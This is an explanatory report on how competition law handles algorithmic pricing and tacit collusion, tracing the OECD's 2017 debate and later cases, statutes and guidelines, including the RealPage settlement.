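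An Italian airline case suggests that much may depend on context. In June 2000, Alitalia introduced a fuel surcharge of about €5 on domestic flights, and other airlines followed. Two months later it announced an increase to about €12 from September, and the others followed again. The Italian authority found intense contacts between the airlines before the first surcharge but none before the increase. It still treated the announcement as an indirect exchange of information, since each airline could see how the others reacted before customers paid the higher surcharge.

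A regional court upheld the decision, saying that announcing a price to customers is not illegal in itself but that Alitalia had done so in the context of earlier collusion. The case is therefore a weak precedent against programs with no such history. But the practice in Italy's own example, where algorithms announce increases at night when few people are shopping, might be easier to prosecute in one respect. A shop would struggle to explain how customers benefit from a price they almost never see, whereas an airline can say that passengers benefit from advance notice.

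### Who answers for the program

The background note took its options on liability from Salil Mehra, an American law professor. Responsibility could fall on the program, on the people who use it, or on nobody. The EU held that the users are responsible. Under EU law, a firm is liable for what its employees do, and for what outside consultants do under its direction or control. The EU delegation applied the same rule to algorithms and said it would hold even if programs learned on their own to collude explicitly.

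The US Department of Justice suggested that a wider group could be responsible, including whoever created or sold the algorithm. Russia's competition law applies to companies, organizations, authorities and individuals, but the country's Federal Antimonopoly Service said it would be difficult to determine the responsibility of engineers whose machines are "educated" to coordinate prices by themselves.

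Gal thought a supplier should not be able to "hide behind the algorithm". If the algorithm's designers could have prevented a certain reaction to market conditions, their failure to do so should count against the supplier. She compared this to a self-driving car, whose autonomy does not make all of its decisions permissible.

But these answers mostly settle who would be liable for a violation, and do not make previously legal conduct illegal. An employee who watches competitors' websites and matches their prices does not break cartel law, so treating a program as an employee does not make its price-matching illegal either.

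A further difficulty is that a concerted practice requires firms to replace competition with cooperation "knowingly". Singapore pointed out in its submission to the OECD that firms using pricing algorithms may not do this knowingly. A company can be liable for a cartel that its employees formed without senior managers' knowledge, but in that case at least one person at the company knew. If two learning programs reached the same result as a cartel, perhaps nobody at either company would know.

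### The dispute over an enforcement gap

BIAC told the roundtable that it was "not convinced" there was any enforcement gap. In its submission, it argued that tacit collusion requires transparency, a way to punish deviations, and customers and outside competitors who cannot disrupt the arrangement. It said markets rarely meet all these conditions, and it expected more customized products and prices to make collusion harder. Sellers using the same algorithm may also charge different prices because their data differ. Even where an authority finds tacit collusion, the collusion might have occurred without the software.

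Jenny put BIAC's position to Ezrachi, who answered that the law is designed to catch agreements, not to condemn rational reactions to a market. BIAC responded that it was hard to say whether there was a gap when nobody knew the size of the problem.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. BIAC accepted in its submission that Article 101 does not cover tacit collusion, although a group of firms may sometimes abuse a joint dominant position. The sides mainly disagreed about how often algorithms cause harm that the law cannot reach, and in 2017 neither had much evidence. Later findings from German petrol stations weaken BIAC's argument that the problem is rare. They don't prove that the law has a gap, because the stations may have shared a supplier, and existing law might cover that.

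Ezrachi did not want to close the gap by widening the definition of "agreement", because he thought this could harm legal certainty. BIAC also opposed a wider definition because it saw no need for one.

Authorities that rely on price data may also miss collusion that is already illegal. Singapore's submission drew on a 2015 study by the consultancy DotEcon, which found that automated sellers would be better than people at detecting and punishing price cuts, and less likely to pursue short-run gains. The study warned that tacit collusion supported by common algorithms might be hard to detect, and said it was unclear how far the law could address it. The UK added that where businesses can see each other's prices instantly, unlawful collusion and mere parallel conduct may look very similar.

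### Gal's middle course

Gal proposed a way for cartel law to cover some tacit collusion without banning all of it. She would leave alone firms that have colluded tacitly for years and then each separately use a program to apply the same pricing method, on the grounds that the law should not treat conduct more harshly when a program carries it out than when a person does. Her proposal targeted software that makes coordination easier.

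Such software could count as a facilitating practice, because firms choose whether to adopt it. In some jurisdictions, courts can infer an agreement when competitors adopt such a practice in parallel and it has no offsetting benefit for customers. The reasoning is that a firm would have no motive to adopt the practice unless it expected the others to coordinate. Even Turner, who had opposed treating tacit collusion as an agreement, accepted that facilitating practices could amount to one, because a court can order firms to stop a specific practice without telling them what to charge.

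Gal would relax the requirement that the practice have no benefits. As Mehra observed, almost any pricing algorithm has a business justification, because it reduces the need for staff and works faster. She would have authorities ask whether the algorithm makes a jointly profitable price noticeably easier to reach or maintain, and whether the firm has a neutral or pro-competitive reason for using it. If the firm has such a reason, authorities would weigh the benefits against the harm and check whether the firm could get the benefits without the part of the program that causes the harm. A shop could keep software that forecasts demand but have to remove a function that reveals its planned responses to competitors.

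She listed five warning signs that would justify a closer look where prices are parallel and above the competitive level:

- Suppliers knowingly use similar algorithms although better ones are available.
- They knowingly use similar data although it is neither the only source nor the best, or they make useful data easier for rivals to see.
- They train learning algorithms on similar examples, again when they had alternatives.
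- They automatically tie their prices to the same benchmark, such as one supplier's price.
- They reveal their algorithms or databases, which customers generally do not need.

This is more workable than Kaplow's approach because it gives firms particular things to avoid, but it may miss the hardest cases. Ezrachi's supplier sells the best algorithm on the market, so its customers would not trigger the first warning sign. In some later simulations, learning programs reached high prices through statistical mistakes, without any ability to punish a rival. Removing every retaliatory rule would not prevent that, and it is hard to say what else the designer should have avoided. Gal also acknowledged that authorities would have to separate the algorithm's effect from that of general online transparency, which firms would have anyway.

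The background note also pointed to section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act as a more flexible standard. It prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement, so the FTC could in principle challenge a firm that adopted a facilitating algorithm on its own. But courts have limited this power. In 1984 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order against manufacturers of lead additives for petrol, whose practices included announcing price increases in advance. The court said that without an agreement, the FTC needed something like evidence of an anti-competitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. If Mehra is right that firms can easily justify pricing software, few would lack such a reason.

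### Where the delegations agreed and parted

The authorities that addressed the question agreed that competition law covers software used to carry out an agreement, and none proposed an immediate change to the definition of "agreement". They differed over what to do when there is no agreement.

The United States relied on merger control to limit interdependent pricing, partly because its agencies find it difficult to devise a remedy for the pricing itself. The agencies considered this approach still appropriate for algorithms. However, merger control helps only when firms want to merge, so it would not address fifty independent sellers who all adopt fast pricing software. The OECD's model implies that speed matters most in that situation.

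The UK had a broader option because its Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market without showing that any firm broke the law. If it finds an adverse effect on competition, it can require the firms to take action. It therefore had less need to decide whether two programs had "agreed". The EU wanted to keep using merger control and to prevent manufacturers from fixing resale prices, while leaving open what might count as communication.

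The delegations were furthest apart on self-learning programs. The United States set them aside as "too speculative to consider at this time". The UK called the potential harm novel and untested, and said any case would require careful thought about how existing legal concepts applied. Italy considered its law adequate as long as algorithms implemented or facilitated an infringement, but expected harder questions once they could recognize their interdependence and adapt without human input. Russia expected computers to soon replace the calls and letters of human cartels, and was already asking how its legislation could apply to computers.

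## The remedies proposed in 2017 and what governments have adopted

The mildest remedy raised at the roundtable needs no government action, because customers could use algorithms of their own. The OECD's executive summary noted that price comparison services and group purchasing can steer customers to sellers outside a collusive arrangement. A large enough order also gives a colluding seller a reason to undercut the others. If a shop earns $50 on each television and sells 100 a day, its daily profit is $5,000. A buying group that offers to take 10,000 televisions at a margin of $30 would give the shop $300,000, or 60 days' profit, and the sale would be over before any rival's software could respond. But thousands of customers have to organize first, which is hard for products such as petrol that people buy in small amounts. Comparison sites also make it easier for sellers to monitor each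 other's prices.

### Studies, mergers and commitments

Authorities can study a market without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The OECD Secretariat saw such studies as a way for authorities to learn whether algorithms commonly lead to coordination, and in which industries, before deciding what to do about it. A study doesn't lower prices by itself, but it might lead to new legislation, an investigation of particular firms or a voluntary code of conduct for pricing software.

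Authorities have worried about tacit collusion mainly when a merger would reduce the number of competitors from three to two. Ezrachi and Stucke thought algorithms might spread tacit collusion to markets with five or six significant sellers, and the Secretariat suggested that authorities also examine mergers from four to three and even from five to four. Ezrachi and Stucke also wanted authorities to look more closely at mergers between firms that compete with each other in several markets, since a program might learn to punish a rival's price cut on one product by cutting the price of another.

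In later simulations with language models, three sellers kept prices much higher than four did, which gives the lower threshold some support. However, a stricter test would also block some mergers that would have cut costs, based on a prediction about software. The American agencies took a smaller step in their 2023 merger guidelines by counting pricing algorithms among the tools that can make rivals' behavior easier to observe.

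An authority that already has a case against a firm can accept commitments from it. The firm might commit to running a special compliance programme, or to acting once someone detects that its algorithm is harming competition, much as websites take down content after a court order. The Secretariat acknowledged that finding a suitable remedy for conduct driven by an algorithm could be a "delicate task".

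### Inspecting and testing algorithms

Ezrachi and Stucke also considered having authorities audit the code of pricing programs, but doubted that this would work. A program's instructions are usually to maximize profit, not to collude. Learning programs may change faster than auditors can review them, and it is hard to make a program ignore prices that anyone can see.

Avigdor Gal instead proposed auditing the data that goes into the program. This costs much less, and it could reveal whether a firm sets its prices using sensitive information it should not have. It would not catch two learning programs that use only each other's public prices.

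Ezrachi and Stucke also suggested running algorithms in a "sand box", a simulated market in which officials could watch what happened to prices. But authorities would have far more pricing algorithms to review than mergers, and in 2017 they lacked the expertise. A test's result may also depend on which rivals the authority picks. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs lost most of their price increase when they faced unfamiliar rivals. A program might therefore pass the test and still keep prices high alongside the rivals it learned with.

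### Rules on software and prices

Governments could restrict what a pricing algorithm may react to. The OECD Secretariat gave the examples of requiring a program to ignore the most recent price changes or to respond only to the industry's average price. If one of fifty shops cuts its price by $10, the average falls by only 20 cents, so the other programs have little to react to. With only two shops, the averaging rule achieves nothing, because each can work out the other's price from the average.

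The Secretariat thought that design rules would probably restrict competition less than delays or price caps, although they might hold back innovation and an agency would have to check compliance. They could also backfire, because in later research, ignoring competitors was one of the flaws that led programs to high prices.

A more direct approach is to lengthen the retaliation lag, the time rivals take to detect and react to a price cut. Governments could make firms wait before changing a price, or hold each new offer open for a minimum period, which would delay rivals' reactions. Secret discounts would delay detection. But these measures would make it harder for customers to compare offers, and prices would adjust more slowly to supply and demand.

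The OECD's own model suggests that a delay would have to be long to prevent collusion. In the worked example, a hundred firms could sustain collusion if they responded within 37 days, so a delay of a day or a week would not stop them. A one-day delay would prevent collusion only if there were more than about 3,650 sellers. Where firms can't observe one another reliably, a delay might help them collude, as it helped the lysine cartel. Bichler and colleagues' language models competed harder when they set prices less often, but they also received less information, so the delay may not explain the result.

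Price caps are the most intrusive option, and they could raise prices. If sellers all want to charge more but cannot settle on a price between $21 and $27, a legal maximum of $25 gives them one, which economists call a focal point. A cap also gives firms less reason to innovate or improve quality.

### Why the Secretariat advised caution

The OECD Secretariat listed design rules, delays and price caps to start a debate and did not recommend them. It said it was hard to justify rules against conduct that nobody had yet observed. Regulation could also create barriers to entry and discourage firms from investing in better algorithms.

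It was also sceptical of transparency. The German Chancellor, Angela Merkel, had called for companies such as Google and Facebook to publish their algorithms because she was concerned about how they shape what people read. Publishing pricing software, however, could do harm. Suppose a petrol station had to publish a program that matches every price cut within a minute and follows every increase. Its competitors would learn that they could not gain by undercutting it and could safely raise their own prices. They could also copy the program. And even with the published code of a learning system, people might not be able to tell why it had set a particular price.

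### The RealPage settlement

The most important case since 2017 concerns a shared pricing service much like the one Ezrachi imagined. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reports that the US Department of Justice and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added property managers as defendants in January 2025. The Department alleged that the software relied on private data from competing landlords and had features that pushed rents up and limited reductions.

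The Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public, competitively sensitive data when its software calculates rents.
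- It may train its models on non-public data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- Some of its models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than the whole country.
- It may not offer features that limit landlords' independent pricing decisions.
- It may not collect sensitive information for its recommendations through market surveys, or pass such information on through its pricing advisors.
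- It must accept a court-appointed monitor.

This most resembles the 2017 proposal to limit what an algorithm may react to, combined with the proposals for commitments and an audit of data. But it restricts the use of private data, while the Secretariat had in mind limits on reacting to rivals' prices in general. Landlords can still share software, and a landlord's own program can still learn from public listings. In a July 2026 filing in the same case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) stated that information does not become non-public or competitively sensitive merely because a third party sells it by subscription.

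The settlement does not decide whether the landlords' arrangement had the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. RealPage agreed to it without a trial or any admission, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a pro-enforcement group criticized the settlement, but the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem.

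Several landlords have settled too. Cortland agreed not to train or run any pricing model on competitors' sensitive data, and not to use outside pricing software without a monitor's supervision. A judge approved Greystar's settlement in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

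Renters brought their own class actions against dozens of landlords. A federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) said this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

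### Shared software in courts, statutes and guidelines

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests alleged that competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had inflated room prices by using the same pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that the hotels' separate licences for the software did not restrain trade under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The guests had not alleged that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another, and the hotels were free to reject its recommendations. Before the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, so the court did not decide what evidence would prove such a conspiracy.

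Two states have since made such cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using them as part of a conspiracy or coercing another firm into adopting a recommended price. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, so plus factors are less of an obstacle at the start of a lawsuit.

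New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to rental housing but goes further. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that gathers and analyses data from two or more landlords. RealPage sued to block the law on free-speech grounds.

The European Commission addressed a similar question in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Under these guidelines, firms may be exchanging information unlawfully if they subscribe to the same pricing tool and the tool uses their sensitive data. According to *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) by Business at OECD (BIAC), the Commission considered in the draft that a shared pricing rule, such as always charging 5% less than a particular competitor, would probably be illegal even if the firms had never explicitly agreed to align their prices. Feeding public data into pricing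 software remained legal. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took the same view of public and sensitive data in its 2023 guidance, and published a short guide for businesses in November 2024.

| Measure | Question or remedy from 2017 | Shared software or data | A firm's own self-learning program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealPage settlement | Limits on an algorithm's inputs, with a monitor | Restricts private data and some features | Not covered if it uses public data |
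| *Gibson v. Cendyn* | Whether buying from the same supplier breaks cartel law | Separate licences were lawful on the facts alleged | Not addressed |
| California's AB 325 | How much evidence of an agreement a plaintiff needs | Covered if the software uses competitors' data | Not covered |
| New York's rent law | Whether to ban a facilitating practice | Covered, for rental housing only | Not covered if only one landlord's data goes in |
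| EU guidelines | When indirect contact becomes collusion | Covers sensitive data and common pricing rules | Independent adaptation remains legal |

Shared software has not always led to liability in Europe either. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) describes a French complaint that pricing software had helped car manufacturers coordinate the prices of spare parts. The accused were cleared in November 2022. Luxembourg's competition authority found that taxi operators on the Webtaxi booking service had a price-fixing agreement, because one algorithm set every fare. But it exempted the agreement because the system was more efficient and benefited passengers.

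In a 2021 study, Japan's competition authority considered firms that don't know their software is coordinating their prices. It suggested that the software's supplier could be liable for monopolizing the market if it provided the great majority of the pricing algorithms used there. This partly answers Singapore's worry in 2017 that firms might not collude "knowingly", but only where one supplier is dominant.

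Other governments have mostly followed the 2017 advice to study markets first. Canada's Competition Bureau opened an investigation in 2024 into a company that gives pricing guidance to petrol stations, and in 2025 it confirmed another into rent-setting algorithms. Italy's competition authority studied air fares to Sicily and Sardinia, and the OECD's 2025 paper reports that this led to a legislative initiative to regulate prices on those routes, the remedy the OECD had favoured least. The study's preliminary report had found that airlines did not yet use artificial intelligence widely and that most of their pricing tools still relied on fixed rules and human control.

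### What the OECD revised

The Competition Committee returned to the subject on 14 June 2023, at a roundtable that also covered firms that use algorithms to exclude rivals or exploit customers. The Secretariat now had some market evidence, from German petrol stations, but still knew of no case in which programs had learned to collude by themselves. It paid more attention to competitors that share a supplier of pricing software. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023) suggests that authorities look for markets where firms use third-party pricing software, because these may be the most susceptible to collusion.

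The clearest change was in auditing algorithms. In 2017 the Secretariat said that agencies were not equipped to test algorithms. By 2023 it was "generally becoming accepted" that they sometimes had to examine algorithms directly. They could start with internal documents, then compare a program's inputs with its outputs, and ask for the program itself only if necessary. Authorities had also hired people who could do this work. Of those surveyed, 11 of 35 had a data unit at the end of 2019, and 19 of 32 had one in 2022.

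The OECD's 2023 background note also discussed two newer proposals from Michal Gal. Under the first, a regulator would subsidize a supplier to run a "disruptive algorithm" that charges low prices and disrupts the other suppliers' coordination. Under the second, the regulator would freeze the cheapest seller's price for a period. Rivals could then undercut that seller knowing it could not respond, so the freeze would encourage price cuts rather than just slow all price changes. The regulator would still have to choose the supplier or enforce the freeze, and the OECD cited no government that had tried either proposal.

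In its reply, BIAC again opposed a wider definition of "agreement" and argued that authorities already had the powers they needed. It also opposed the forced publication of algorithms, partly because competitors could design their own to anticipate and coordinate with a published one. BIAC said that if independently run algorithms arrived at similar prices, lowering those prices would be a matter for price regulation, not competition policy.

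BIAC accepted that authorities could examine algorithms, but wanted them to start with the specifications, the documents in which people set out a program's goal, inputs and outputs. This would work well for a product like RealPage's, because its specifications should list competitors' private data as an input. It would probably reveal little about programs like those in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, whose only goal was profit.

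By 2025 there were still few cases, and the OECD's paper for the G7 countries said it was too early to judge how much enforcement would follow. Businesses that commented to Japan's competition authority thought it "somewhat unrealistic" that separate firms' algorithms would move in parallel, because each algorithm learns from its own company's data.

The Committee's June 2026 roundtable dealt with information sharing more generally. In its background paper, the OECD Secretariat warned that even aggregated data can help firms coordinate if it lets them infer what their rivals are doing. It also said that authorities had moved away from fixed rules about when data is old enough to be safe. The EU used to presume that data more than a year old was historic, and the United States had a three-month threshold for healthcare until 2023. The EU now looks at features of each market, such as the usual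 length of contracts. The RealPage settlement sets a fixed limit of 12 months, but this may still fit the newer approach because many apartment leases last a year.
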